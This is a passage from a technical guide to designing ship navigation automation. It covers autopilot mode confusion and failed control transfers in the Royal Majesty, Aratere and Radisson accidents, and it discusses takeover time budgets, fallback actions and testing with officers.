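Previous signal failures had usually set off this alarm and made the map jump on the radar screen, so the officers had learned to treat a steady map and a silent alarm as proof that the position was good. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop checking the main indicator, in this case the letters on the receiver, and wait for the backup to warn them.

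Wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel. Nobody noticed the fault for about 33 hours. The 24 hours in Lee and See's review is too short, while the "more than 34 hours" in the accident report fits the time since departure rather than since the signal failed. During that time, the officers had several chances to discover the error:

| When | What was available | What happened |
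|---|---|---|
| Throughout | "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | Officers copied positions from the same screen every hour without noticing the letters. |
| Throughout | Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system based on land | Officers treated it as a backup. It showed the correct position when they checked after the grounding. |
| 6:45–7:20 p.m. | A radar echo where they expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lane | The chief officer took it for that buoy without seeing it. It was probably another buoy, 15 miles away. |
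| From about 8:30 p.m. | A yellow light, then high red lights to port | Lookouts reported them. The second officer took no action. |
| By 9:45 p.m. | No sign of the next buoy | The second officer told the master that he had seen it. |
| After 10:10 p.m. | Blue and white water ahead | A lookout reported it. The second officer took no action. |
| Up to 40 minutes before | Shallow water under the ship | The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three. |

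The hourly positions on the paper chart came from the same faulty receiver that fed the console, so they could not independently check it. The chief officer testified that he had also compared the receiver with Loran-C at five and six o'clock, and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the buoy he passed soon afterwards, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems.

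The second officer's false report to the master is difficult to excuse, and he ignored repeated sightings. But his explanation for the missing buoy, that the radar might not have picked it up, was plausible to someone who believed the map. The investigators wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". They attributed the grounding to over-reliance, poor training and deficient design, as well as to the second officer's inaction.

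### A suspected mode change on the *Aratere*

The New Zealand ferry *Aratere* had a similar problem with more warnings on the bridge. On 29 September 2004, it was entering Tory Channel, a narrow passage in the Marlborough Sounds, with 292 people on board. The track-steering system should have turned the ship to port, but the ship went straight on. The mate called out its growing distance from the track. When the ship was about 100 metres off track, the master switched to manual steering and turned hard to port. The ship came within about 100 metres of a rock.

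In *passenger freight ferry Aratere, loss of mode awareness leading to near grounding*, New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) concludes that the ferry's system had "probably" dropped from track steering to ordinary autopilot, which holds a course and does not turn at waypoints. If the master had waited perhaps five seconds longer, the ship would probably have grounded at speed.

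They identified three possible triggers for the system's return to autopilot. High ground might have blocked a satellite signal. The strong tide might have made the ship's speeds through the water and over the ground look inconsistent. Or the measured distance from the track might have jumped by more than 12 metres in one second.

Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s console, the *Aratere*'s displayed the mode, in yellow text for track steering, blue for autopilot and blue-green for manual. An alarm should also have sounded, at least for the first two triggers. But warnings accumulated on the screen, which showed only their number and type. To read one, an officer had to press a button that also cancelled it. The voice recorder picked up a double beep as the ship entered the channel. TAIC thought this might have been the mode alarm and a routine one, such as the alert for an approaching turn, sounding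 almost simultaneously, and that an officer might have cancelled both out of habit.

The controls also did little to make the active mode clear. After selecting autopilot on the steering panel, an officer pressed a button marked "sail" on the radar unit once for one mode and twice for track steering.

The mode explanation remains unproven. The master recalled the text changing from yellow to blue-green when he took the wheel. If he was right, track steering had been active all along and had failed to turn the ship. TAIC suggested that he might have remembered the change he normally saw. The system worked again within minutes, and neither the manufacturer nor a technician found a fault, which supports the mode explanation but doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. Marine Link's *Near Miss in New Zealand* (2005) also reported that the cause had not been definitely determined and that the harbourmaster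 had banned automated navigation systems in those waters. The same ferry ran aground in 2024 after its crew received a new steering system they did not fully understand, according to Marine Link's *Grounding* (2024).

### Checking the modes before building the aid

A designer can look for hidden mode changes on paper. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, set out a mathematical way of asking whether a display gives the operator the necessary information about the machine. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed this into a procedure that a designer can follow in four steps:

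1. List the machine's states and every event that moves it from one to another, including events that nobody commands.
2. Make a second model from what the operator is told by the screen and the instructions.
3. Run both models together through every possible sequence of events.
4. Look for places where the same display can lead to different behaviour.

The following invented autopilot has three modes and one button, marked AUTO:

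| Mode | Screen | Officer presses AUTO | Position signal fails | Ship reaches a waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | MANUAL | Changes to heading-hold | No change | No automatic turn |
| Heading-hold | AUTO | Changes to route-following if the position signal is good; otherwise no change | No change | No automatic turn |
| Route-following | AUTO | Changes to heading-hold | **Changes to heading-hold** | Automatic turn |

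Turning the wheel always selects manual mode. When the position signal returns, the mode stays as it is.

For the second model, suppose the instructions read: "Press AUTO once to hold the heading and again to follow the route. Press it again to return to heading-hold. Turn the wheel to steer by hand." They don't mention the position signal. Since the screen shows AUTO in two modes, the officer has to keep track by remembering the button presses. Running the models together produces this sequence:

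| Event | Actual mode | Screen | Mode the officer believes is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | MANUAL | Manual |
| Officer presses AUTO | Heading-hold | AUTO | Heading-hold |
| Officer presses AUTO | Route-following | AUTO | Route-following |
| Position signal fails | **Heading-hold** | AUTO | **Route-following** |
| Position signal returns | **Heading-hold** | AUTO | **Route-following** |
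| Officer presses AUTO to hold the heading | **Route-following** | AUTO | **Heading-hold** |

If the ship reaches a waypoint after the signal fails, it will miss the turn, much as the *Aratere* apparently did. After the last press, the officer thinks the ship will go straight on, but it turns at the next waypoint, even though he has followed the instructions correctly throughout.

A full search shows whether there are other problems. The machine has five states, because manual and heading-hold can each occur with or without a position signal, while route-following needs one. With the officer's three possible beliefs, this gives 15 combinations. Starting in manual, the two models can reach eight of them. The officer is right in five, and the other three are the mismatches in the last three rows.

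Replacing AUTO with HEADING and ROUTE tells an officer who reads the screen after every event which mode is active, but the display still fails the check. When it shows HEADING, pressing the button starts the route if the position signal is good and does nothing if the signal is lost, and the officer can't tell from the display which will happen. Adding a permanent line that reads "Position good" or "Position lost" resolves the ambiguity by giving each of the five states its own display.

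The same reasoning exposes the flaw in the *Royal Majesty*'s console, which showed the same map whether or not the autopilot could correct for drift. The receiver on its own would have passed the check, since it displayed "DR". The check assumes that the operator reads everything and draws the right conclusion, which those officers did not. It also covers only the events the designer included, so it would have found no problem on the *Royal Majesty* if the model had left out a loose antenna cable.

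Real systems are also much larger. Ten settings with two positions each already produce 1,024 combinations, so researchers use software to search them. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's review of this work describes how such software is used to find potential mode confusion. The proofs apply to a suitably scaled model, not to the machine itself. In one application to cars, researchers checked the international adaptive cruise control standard for four kinds of design flaw known to contribute to mode confusion. They found 116 instances and, after modelling eight driving situations, judged 62 potentially dangerous. A designer could correct faults like these before drivers encountered them, but the figures don't predict how many drivers would be confused.

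### Remedies and the evidence for them

Most of the evidence for better mode displays comes from accidents. Investigators can establish that a warning was missing or easy to overlook, but they can't test whether a better one would have worked, so the remedies below are reasonable but unproven.

**Removing a mode** eliminates every confusion that involves it. The 737 survey suggests starting with features that pilots rarely use and don't understand. Pilots sent in 14 reports about such features and commented that they weren't critical. The cargo ship's autopilot needs manual steering, heading-hold and route-following, but it probably doesn't need a second kind of route-following activated by a double press. The harbourmaster's ban in Tory Channel went further, leaving ships with only manual steering in the most dangerous stretch. This removes the risk of a silent fallback there, but crews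 lose the precision of automatic steering where the channel is narrowest.

**Navigation aids should announce every change that the operator did not command.** After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It also wanted autopilots to compare independent position receivers, so that an alarm would not depend on the same inputs as the position it was checking. To find silent failures in advance, it recommended that designers list how each component can fail, trace the effects through the whole system, and repeat this once the equipment is installed.

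The *Aratere* shows why an alarm alone may not be enough. If TAIC's explanation is correct, the crew probably heard an alarm for the mode change and took it for a routine one. On the cargo ship, a mode change should have its own sound, which the officer should not be able to cancel with the button that dismisses waypoint alerts. The message should also give the reason for the change, which people in the IIHS video experiment often couldn't work out.

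**Display the next action as well as the mode.** The 747 pilots sometimes read a mode label without working out its consequences, so the display should do that work for them:

| Situation on the cargo ship | Mode name only | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Following the route | ROUTE | "Turn to 340° in 4 min" |
| Holding the new heading after an accepted turn | HEADING | "Holding 030°. No turn planned. Shoal in 6 min" |
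| Position lost while following the route | HEADING | "Position lost. Holding 000°. Will not turn at waypoint" |

The chart should show the same mode as the message. If the autopilot is holding a heading, the ship's predicted track should run straight past the waypoint, even though the planned route turns there. Drawing only the planned route would encourage the officer to assume that the ship will follow it. Van de Merwe and colleagues' results on transparency support this approach indirectly, though the navigators in their study did not have to detect a mode change. A predicted track based on a false position would still mislead the officer.

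**Different functions should have different controls.** Aviation Today gives the example that some people prefer several remote controls to one that keeps controlling the wrong device. The example isn't a test, but the formal check supports separate controls. If the invented autopilot had separate HEADING and ROUTE buttons, the last mismatch would disappear, because pressing HEADING could never start the route. The other two mismatches would remain because they begin with a signal failure, so the autopilot would still need to announce mode changes.

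Separate buttons also need to be easy to tell apart, as the trouble with the cruise-control buttons in Ford's 2019 tests suggests. On the cargo ship, the officer may have to find HEADING in the dark while watching another vessel. The two buttons should differ in shape and position as well as label, and as soon as he presses one, the screen should confirm what the ship will do next.

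## Handing control over and taking it back

An officer may still have to stop the autopilot even when he knows exactly what it will do next. In a handover, the aid starts the transfer of control to the officer because it detects that it has reached a limit. In a takeover, the officer starts the transfer, usually because he has noticed something wrong. If the aid misses a wooden boat, only the officer can start the transfer, so a designer who plans only for handovers leaves out the cargo ship's most dangerous failure.

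### The steps of a transfer

Some events that trigger a handover can be predicted long in advance. For example, the cargo ship's aid must not operate within two miles of a harbour entrance. The planned route shows when the ship will reach that limit, so the aid can alert the officer to take control 15 minutes before. Other triggers come without notice, such as a camera failure, a burst of heavy rain or a small vessel ahead that the ship cannot clear by the required distance, whichever way it turns.

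The alert then needs a sound as well as a message so that it reaches the officer while he is looking at something else. Next he has to regain situation awareness. He already has most of it if he has been following the traffic, but almost none if he has been correcting charts for 20 minutes.

The operator decides whether to turn, slow down or call the other vessel, and only then needs the controls. On many ships the rudder and the engine transfer separately, so he could have control of one without the other. Finally, he needs confirmation that his commands are taking effect. If he never responds, the aid needs a fallback action it can take without him.

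In a takeover, the officer has already seen the danger and decided what to do before he touches the controls. This saves time, but the automation is still steering by its own plan, and the officer's command will probably conflict with it.

### The grounding of the *Aratere*

In 2024 the *Aratere*, the ferry that had nearly grounded in Tory Channel 20 years earlier, ran aground after its crew tried and failed to take over from the autopilot. That May its operator, Interislander, had replaced the steering controls with a system from the Norwegian company Kongsberg but kept the autopilot, which came from another manufacturer. The ferry then made 83 crossings in three weeks.

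On the evening of 21 June, the ship left Picton with 48 people on board. The night master was in command and supervising another master, who was getting to know the ship again and directing its navigation. The plan included a three-degree turn to starboard off Mabel Island, then a much larger one at a headland called the Snout.

The autopilot was in a mode that held a course until someone pressed "execute", which started the next programmed turn. Once the ship passed a waypoint, the autopilot selected the following turn by itself. The final report by TAIC, approved in April 2026, gives the times:

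| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:25:54 | The ship passes the Mabel Island waypoint. |
| 21:26:01 | The crew engage the autopilot on a heading of 028°. |
| 21:26:30 | The visiting master presses "execute", expecting a turn of three degrees. The autopilot applies 9 degrees of starboard rudder and begins the turn for the Snout. |
| About 21:27:01 | The night master sees that the ship is heading for the shore and orders the wheel hard to port. |
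| Next 42 seconds | The crew repeatedly try to transfer the steering. The autopilot keeps it. |
| 21:27:43 | The night master sets both engines to full astern. The speed is 13 knots. |
| 21:28:06 | Someone uses the emergency tillers, and the rudders move to port. |
| 21:28:50 | The ship is aground. |

The ship had passed the waypoint seven seconds before the crew engaged the autopilot, so the three-degree turn was never available. TAIC reports that the autopilot began a 34-degree turn, although the planned course of 033° and the new course of 73.8° are about 41 degrees apart. The new course was shown on the electronic chart but not at the button. A message beside the button, such as "Execute: turn to 074°", would have given the visiting master a chance to notice the mistake before pressing it.

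After the night master saw the danger, it took about 65 seconds to get the rudders to port. At 13 knots, a ship covers more than 400 metres in that time. The new controls transferred steering to the wheel only if the wheel and autopilot rudder commands were within two degrees of each other, or if someone held the takeover button down for five seconds. The crew knew neither rule, and the system did not clearly indicate why the transfer had failed.

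The old controls had transferred steering whether or not the commands matched. The crew had normally matched them anyway, as good practice, so most transfers on the new system had worked. Crew members recalled one earlier transfer that had gone wrong in a similar way. Their training came from a different master, who had received a "5-minute handover" from a Kongsberg technician and passed it on when he or she could. The manual covered the product in general rather than the *Aratere*'s installation, and the managers ashore had not heard of the five-second press either.

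In a statement published with the report, TAIC's *Ferry grounding reveals risks when safety-critical upgrades overlook operational impacts*, the chief investigator criticised Interislander for treating the new system as a like-for-like replacement. TAIC also blamed practices on the bridge, where there had been no thorough briefing and the night master was both training a colleague and checking that colleague's navigation. TAIC thought it very likely that a crew following the company's procedures would have avoided the turn or noticed it sooner, and that a crew trained on the new controls would have corrected it before the ship grounded.

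International rules require that a crew can establish manual steering immediately in hazardous waters. The ship *Aratere* had a pair of small tillers for this that overrode every other steering command, but the crew spent about a minute trying the wheel first, as most people would. Designers should make sure that the control people reach for in an emergency works.

### Whether turning the wheel hard over blocked the transfer

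The transfer of control depended on the wheel's command matching the autopilot's. The crew were right to turn the wheel away from the shore, but doing so made the two commands less alike and may have prevented the transfer.

In TAIC's final account, the helmsman pressed the takeover button first and then turned the wheel hard to port. The wheel was amidships, which commands a straight rudder, when the officer of the watch pressed the button again. In an earlier TAIC summary, three people in turn pressed the button and turned the wheel hard to port. If so, the wheel may already have been turned to port when the second and third people pressed the button. The comparison below covers both accounts, using the autopilot's initial 9 degrees and taking hard to port as 32 degrees, the angle the port rudder later reached.

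| Wheel when someone presses the button | Difference from the autopilot | Limit of 2° | Limit of 15° |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Amidships | 9° | Refused | Accepted |
| Hard to port | 41° | Refused | Refused |
| 9° to starboard | 0° | Accepted | Accepted |

The 9-degree mismatch was already too large, so turning the wheel hard over did not cause the first refusal, although it widened the mismatch to more than four times its original size. To get a match, the helmsman would have had to steer between 7 and 11 degrees to starboard, towards the shore, before pressing the button, which nobody would do in an emergency without knowing the rule.

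Autopilots often ease the rudder once a ship is turning steadily. If this one eased it to within two degrees of straight ahead, a press at that moment would have worked with the wheel amidships but not with it hard over.

The last column of the comparison matters because Kongsberg later changed the limit. In July 2025, as the *Aratere* approached Tory Channel, one rudder transferred to manual steering while the other stayed on autopilot. The crew abandoned the approach and regained control of both rudders. Kongsberg traced the fault to the narrow limit, widened it to 15 degrees and added the transfer's status to the console screen. With the new limit, the helmsman's first press in 2024 would have worked. An officer who turned the wheel hard over first would still have had to hold the button for five seconds to take control.

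### The *Radisson* and the case for matching controls

Four months after the *Aratere* grounded, engine control failed to transfer between bridge stations on the *Radisson*, a ferry in Québec. Until 2022, chains had linked the levers at the ferry's three bridge stations, so all three moved together. The electronic system that replaced the chains didn't link the levers, so an officer had to set the lever at the station taking over to roughly match the one at the station in control before control would transfer.

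*Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) summarises the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's findings on the ferry *Radisson*, which was crossing the St Lawrence on 18 October 2024 with 94 passengers and nine crew. Soon after departure, the master began to transfer control from the starboard station to the port one and walked across. He did not discover that the port lever did nothing until he tried to slow down. The ferry was then travelling at about 10 knots, and the corner of the wharf was some 250 metres, or 49 seconds, ahead.

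The crew tried the other two stations without success. The master steered away from a moored vessel, and the ferry hit the wharf at 6.3 knots. Five people were injured, contrary to the article's headline.

The TSB found that the indicator lights were small and hard to see in sunlight, and that no sound accompanied a transfer. The written procedure lacked the detail crews needed to complete or check a transfer. Other transfers had failed earlier that spring, and one had also ended in a collision with a dock. Crews had asked for clearer instructions after those failures, but the operator had not yet made the changes.

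According to the first description of the accident, in TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation M24C0256*, the ferry had reported a "total failure" of its bridge control system. From the bridge, a control that blocks a command without showing why looks the same as a broken one. The officer may then spend the remaining time trying to repair or restart equipment that is working as designed. A week after the accident, the operator announced in Société des traversiers du Québec's *Retour du service à deux navires* (2024) that it had added sound signals for control transfers.

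The master could also have discovered the problem much earlier by moving the port lever slightly as soon as he reached it. Designers can build this check into the procedure, so that after every transfer the officer makes a small change and watches the rudder or engine respond while there is still plenty of room. The NTSB had already called for better displays after the ferry *Seastreak Wall Street* hit a Manhattan pier in 2013. It asked the ferry's owner to improve the control system's displays and alerts, and asked the manufacturer to improve the design.

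Matching rules blocked a transfer in two accidents, but removing them carries its own risk. The trawler *Kirkella* collided with another vessel, the *Shovette*, because its controls had no such rule. When control passed from the bridge to the engine room, the engineer had not checked that the two levers agreed, according to IMCA's *Vessel collision caused by mismatch between bridge and engine room control*. The system immediately applied the engine-room setting. MAIB's *Safety flyer to the shipping industry* notes that the manufacturer had supplied over 4,000 systems of this type, most without the optional device that prevents a mismatched transfer.

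For a routine change of station, the system should require the two stations' settings to match, to protect against an unwanted sudden change. It should display both settings and indicate which lever to move. When an officer takes the steering from an autopilot, the wheel should override it whatever the wheel's position, because in an emergency the officer wants a sudden change.

The cargo ship's autopilot already works this way, since turning the wheel always selects manual mode. However, someone who leans on the wheel could disengage the autopilot by accident. Requiring the wheel to turn at least a few degrees and sounding a loud confirmation would reduce that risk. An accidental disengagement that everyone hears is also easier to correct than a takeover that fails without anyone noticing.

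### How long people need

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than on ships. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and four colleagues covered 129 studies of drivers taking control from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, and when the request included sound or vibration. Holding a phone or another device slowed them down.

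These times usually end when the driver first brakes, steers or switches the automation off, but driving well takes longer. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent and they could choose their moment. A time budget of 2.7 seconds would let a driver take the wheel but leave very little time to understand the situation.

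UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for cars that keep their lane without supervision. Since 2023 it has allowed such systems at up to 130 km/h. When the car can foresee an event, such as a motorway exit, it must request that the driver take over, and must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. When an event is unexpected, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the event. After the request, the car keeps driving, strengthens the warning within four seconds, and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. It may begin stopping at once if there is a severe fault.

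The regulation also requires that steering by the driver override the automation once it exceeds a reasonable threshold. No. 157 is a more useful comparison here than the broader rules for automated driving that the same UN forum has since worked on, because it sets times. Ten seconds is enough for most, but not all, drivers in the experiments to respond. The regulation can allow this because the car does not depend on a response. At 130 km/h, braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared stops the car in about nine seconds.

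There is less evidence from ships. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people, some navigators and others gamers, supervise simulated vessels from a remote station. Each person watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, and had 20 or 60 seconds to act once a critical event began. Only some had a decision-support system. Everyone completed a handover and then a takeover.

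People did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Watching for thirty minutes bored them more than watching for five, but affected their performance only slightly. Navigators did not outperform gamers overall. This suggests that seagoing experience won't compensate for too little time, but it doesn't justify replacing navigators, because the experiment tested short interventions rather than a whole voyage.

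The experiment is less suited to comparing handover with takeover, because the handover always came first. By the time of the takeover, participants had practised once and knew something might go wrong. Reversing the order for half the participants would make the comparison fairer. The results still support giving a remote operator one vessel at a time when an alert may leave less than a minute to respond.

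*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) examines a kind of handover that already happens on ships. An officer of the watch who needs help calls the master, who arrives on the bridge knowing little about the situation and may have to take control. The researchers asked 47 masters how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

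| | Average |
|---|---:|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes |
| Routine calls | 6.1 minutes |
| Most recent emergency call: time taken | 3.2 minutes |
| Most recent emergency call: time available | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call: time taken | 3.1 minutes |
| Most stressful call: time available | 8.1 minutes |

Some masters gave times well above the average. For an emergency, nine answered five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. Experience made almost no difference. The masters also took about as long in the most stressful cases as in the most recent ones, although they had less time available. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that a master goes to the bridge as quickly as possible after any call, and learns how urgent it is only after arriving.

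These times are memories and estimates, and people may remember themselves as faster than they were. They include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a remote console would not need to make. But most masters had an officer to brief them. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters called the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. A master who answers an alert from an unattended bridge would have only those alarms and messages.

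### Working out the time budget

The time budget runs from the alert to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. For the cargo ship and the small vessel, closing at 27 knots:

time until the vessels meet = distance at the alert / closing speed

time for the operator = time until they meet − time for the manoeuvre

Suppose the aid detects the vessel at the distances in the capability statement and sounds the alert at once, and the ship needs the last 90 seconds to turn clear.

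| | Clear weather, 15 knots | Heavy rain, 15 knots | Heavy rain, 8 knots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection distance | 3 miles | 1 mile | 1 mile |
| Closing speed | 27 knots | 27 knots | 20 knots |
| Time until they meet | 400 s | 133 s | 180 s |
| Reserved for the manoeuvre | 90 s | 90 s | 90 s |
| **Left for the operator** | **310 s** | **43 s** | **90 s** |

The middle column shows what happens if the officer forgets to slow the ship, or if a squall arrives before the ship has lost speed. This should be rare, because the ship is supposed to slow down before it enters heavy rain.

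The 90 seconds is an invented figure and leaves little margin. The vessels are less than 0.7 miles apart 90 seconds before they meet, and even if the ship could turn 30 degrees instantly, it would pass only about 360 metres from the small vessel. To pass at half a mile with the same turn, it would have to turn about 230 seconds before they met. That would leave the officer roughly 170 seconds in clear weather, but if the small vessel were detected at one mile, it would already be too late. The makers should therefore state whether they are reserving time to pass at a comfortable distance or only to avoid a collision.

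Next, the designer estimates how much time each possible fallback needs. An officer who is on the bridge but busy might take 5 seconds to notice the alert, 30 to find the vessel on the display and through the window, 20 to choose a manoeuvre, and 10 to take the wheel and see the rudder respond, for a total of 65 seconds. The designer would have to replace these guesses with times measured in a simulator, but they are precise enough to rule some people out.

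| Possible fallback | 310 seconds | 43 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Officer already watching this vessel, with a turn in mind | Yes | Possibly; needs testing |
| Officer on the bridge, busy with something else | Yes, with about four minutes to spare | No; 22 seconds short |
| Master called from elsewhere on the ship | Often, but not dependably | No |
| Remote operator with one ship | Probably, if the link and the controls are ready | Only if already watching; needs testing |
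| Remote operator with several ships | Only after tests with that number | No |
| The aid itself | As a last resort | Yes, if it has a safe manoeuvre |

In clear weather, a master who takes the average 2.9 minutes to be ready has 136 seconds left before the vessels meet. One who takes five minutes has ten seconds left, and one who takes ten minutes is too late. In heavy rain at full speed, even the average master would be ready 41 seconds after the vessels met. The master is a useful second person to call, but a designer shouldn't rely on one as the only fallback.

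Slowing to 8 knots gives the busy officer 25 seconds to spare, so the speed limit determines whether he can be the fallback. But a slower ship responds less to its rudder. If the ship needed 120 seconds to turn clear at 8 knots, he would have 60 seconds left, five fewer than he needs. The makers therefore have to measure how long the manoeuvre takes at each permitted speed.

When the aid checks the officer's attention, it should wait less time for a response if he has less time to act. Waiting 30 seconds before repeating the alert is reasonable when he has five minutes, but would use up most of 43 seconds. In the shortest cases, the aid should alert the officer and the master together.

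All these figures apply to boats that the aid detects on time. In the other five of every 100 approaches, the aid may give no alert, and the time budget starts when the officer sees the boat himself.

### What the aid does if nobody responds

A car can usually stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights, which isn't always safe but works in most places. A ship has no equivalent single action. After the *Aratere*'s night master ordered full astern, the port propeller took 21 seconds to begin turning in reverse and the starboard propeller took 38, partly because of a gearbox problem. A stopped ship can also drift ashore or be hit by another vessel. The research vessel on Lake Erie was holding its position when the motorboat hit it.

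The fallback therefore has to depend on the reason for the handover and on the water around the ship. A designer might choose these for the cargo ship:

| Reason for the handover | Fallback | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour limit is approaching | Slow down and stop before reaching it | Deep water, little traffic, and a crew member on the way |
| The satellite position is lost in open water | Hold the heading, slow down and call the master | Radar shows no vessel or coast ahead |
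| A vessel is on a collision course | Turn to starboard at the last safe moment, with the sound signal for that turn | The chart and the radar show room to turn |
| A vessel is on a collision course and there is no room to turn | Full astern, with the sound signal for that | None; this only reduces the damage |

The aid in the sample capability statement can do almost none of this, because it only proposes turns. If the officer collapsed on watch, it would display a correct proposal but could not carry it out, and the ship would collide. To provide a fallback, the makers would have to connect the aid to the engine and let it turn without approval in this one situation, then test both functions and add them to the statement.

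Letting the aid turn the ship by itself is risky because one in five of its proposals is wrong in complex traffic. But by this stage the aid has predicted a collision and nobody has answered. Holding the course is safe only if the prediction is wrong, for example because the vessel is a false echo. If the chart and radar show clear water to starboard, a needless turn would only delay the ship by a few minutes. In crowded or narrow water, a wrong turn could cause a second collision, so slowing the ship may be the only automatic action the makers can justify. They should require a second person on the bridge there rather than rely on the fallback.

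The aid must also return control if the officer wakes up. Any movement of the wheel past the threshold should cancel the fallback immediately, even halfway through a turn.

### A handover display for the cargo ship

An officer calling the master can say what has happened, what worries him and how long they have. The alert should contain the same things, in an order that lets the person act before reading to the end. For the small vessel in heavy rain at 15 knots, it might read:

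| Part of the alert | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| What to do | **TAKE THE WHEEL** |
| Reason | "Small vessel 1.0 mile ahead, no AIS. Collision course." |
| Time left to act | "Turn within 43 s" |
| What the ship is doing | "Autopilot holding 000° at 15 knots" |
| What happens without a response | "Will turn 30° to starboard in 43 s" |
| Who has control | "Rudder: AUTOPILOT. Engine: BRIDGE" |

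The chart should centre on the ship and the small vessel, draw both predicted tracks and hide minor messages. A short spoken phrase, such as "Small vessel ahead, take the wheel", would let the officer look through the window while listening. The same alert should go to the master's cabin with the time, because the surveyed masters seem to have learned how urgent a call was only when they reached the bridge.

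The countdown should show how long the officer has left to act. A countdown to the collision could lead him to think he had 133 seconds to act when he has only 43. The time left to act also depends on the small vessel's speed. If that vessel accelerated from 12 to 20 knots immediately after the alert, the 43 seconds would fall to 13. The aid should recalculate constantly and, when its estimates vary, display the shortest plausible time. If it has no good estimate, "Turn now" is less misleading than a number.

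When the officer turns the wheel, the last line should change to "Rudder: WHEEL", with a distinctive sound. The display should take this from the steering gear's own signal rather than from the button or the wheel, and show the rudder's measured angle beside the angle he ordered. On a ship with two rudders, each needs its own line. This would have shown at once that the *Aratere*'s transfer in 2025 was only half complete.

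If a transfer fails, the message has to explain how the officer can take control. On the *Aratere* in 2024, it could have read: "NOT TRANSFERRED. Autopilot still steering. Hold button 5 s or use tillers." That would have given the crew the information their training had left out. A system designed to always hand over steering on request would not need such a message, but equipment can still fail, and the officer should learn of a failure within a second or two rather than after several attempts.

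The Lake Erie and *Radisson* accidents are also a reason to include a permanent line showing who or what controls the rudder and who or what controls the engine. An officer coming on watch or walking to another station could then check it before needing the controls.

### Giving control back to the aid

The *Aratere*'s trouble began when the crew gave the steering to the autopilot, not when they tried to take it back. Returning control to the aid seems less urgent than taking it, and the officer may do it while thinking about the next task. The aid also resumes a plan he made before the interruption, and the ship may have moved since.

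Suppose the officer steers round the small vessel by hand, passes a waypoint on the way and then presses ROUTE. The autopilot could turn back towards the missed waypoint, head for the next one or start the next programmed turn from the wrong place. Before the autopilot takes the rudder, the screen should show what it will do, such as "Will turn to 340° now and rejoin route in 2 miles", with the track drawn on the chart. The officer would then press a second button to accept. This adds a few seconds, which the officer normally has at that point.

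Before taking control, the aid should check that the ship is within the aid's operating envelope. If it isn't, the aid should refuse and give the reason, such as "Not available: heavy rain, speed above 8 knots", so the operator knows what would have to change. When the rain stops, the aid may offer to resume, but it should wait for the operator to agree. Otherwise, it could turn the ship back onto its route while the operator is steering around something the aid hasn't detected.

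After the transfer, the officer should stay at the wheel until the autopilot has completed its first action. If the screen showed a predicted turn to 340° and the ship settles on 340°, the autopilot is following the plan the officer expects. On the *Aratere*, the night master gave his order 31 seconds after "execute" was pressed. Someone who expected a three-degree turn and was watching the rudder go to nine could have questioned it much sooner.

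## Testing the design with operators before and after release

The cargo ship's time budget is based on a guess that a busy officer needs 65 seconds to take the wheel. Other parts of the design also depend on guesses, for example that officers will read the chart's shading correctly and notice when the mode changes. A designer can check these guesses by testing the aid with officers, and should decide before the tests which results would stop the release.

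### What each kind of test can establish

Interviews are good for finding problems the designer hasn't thought of. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed nine technology designers and five navigators on two partly automated ferries, and observed work on one of them. The navigators described themselves as a backup who took control when needed. The designers saw the navigators as one part of a larger control system, and gave little weight to their skills and rules of thumb except in the most controlled takeovers. A designer with that view might test only the transfers of control that the aid announces. Interviews can't establish how quickly or well operators take control.

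In a desktop study, people judge pictures, videos or a simple simulation on an ordinary computer. This is a cheap way to compare two versions of a display, but it leaves out much of the information available on a ship's bridge. Jose and colleagues showed four officers a display without radar plotting tools, an electronic chart system or a live camera feed. An officer who asks for more information in such a study may only want what the bridge already provides.

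A full simulator has real controls and a view through the windows, and every officer can face the same near-collision without danger. But the officers expect something to happen and know that nobody will be hurt, so a pass is closer to their best performance than to what they would do at four in the morning after a week of night watches. Officers who fail in the simulator would probably fail at sea too.

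Sea trials expose the aid and its operators to real echoes, spray and fatigue, so they are the right place to measure how far away the aid detects a wooden boat. Most dangerous scenarios, including tests of how officers respond to wrong advice, belong in the simulator, because it would be irresponsible to propose a turn into the path of a real vessel. The trial crew could still run some of these tests at sea by adding an imaginary vessel to the display in empty water while a second officer watches the real traffic.

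### A test plan for the cargo ship

The plan below uses 34 officers. They should be watchkeepers from the company's own ships, with its usual mix of ranks, languages and experience, rather than volunteers who like new technology. They should receive the same training that crews will receive. If crews will get a half-hour briefing, giving the test officers two days with the aid's engineers would inflate the results. The simulated bridge should also match the planned conditions at sea, so a company that wants to sail without a separate lookout has to test without one.

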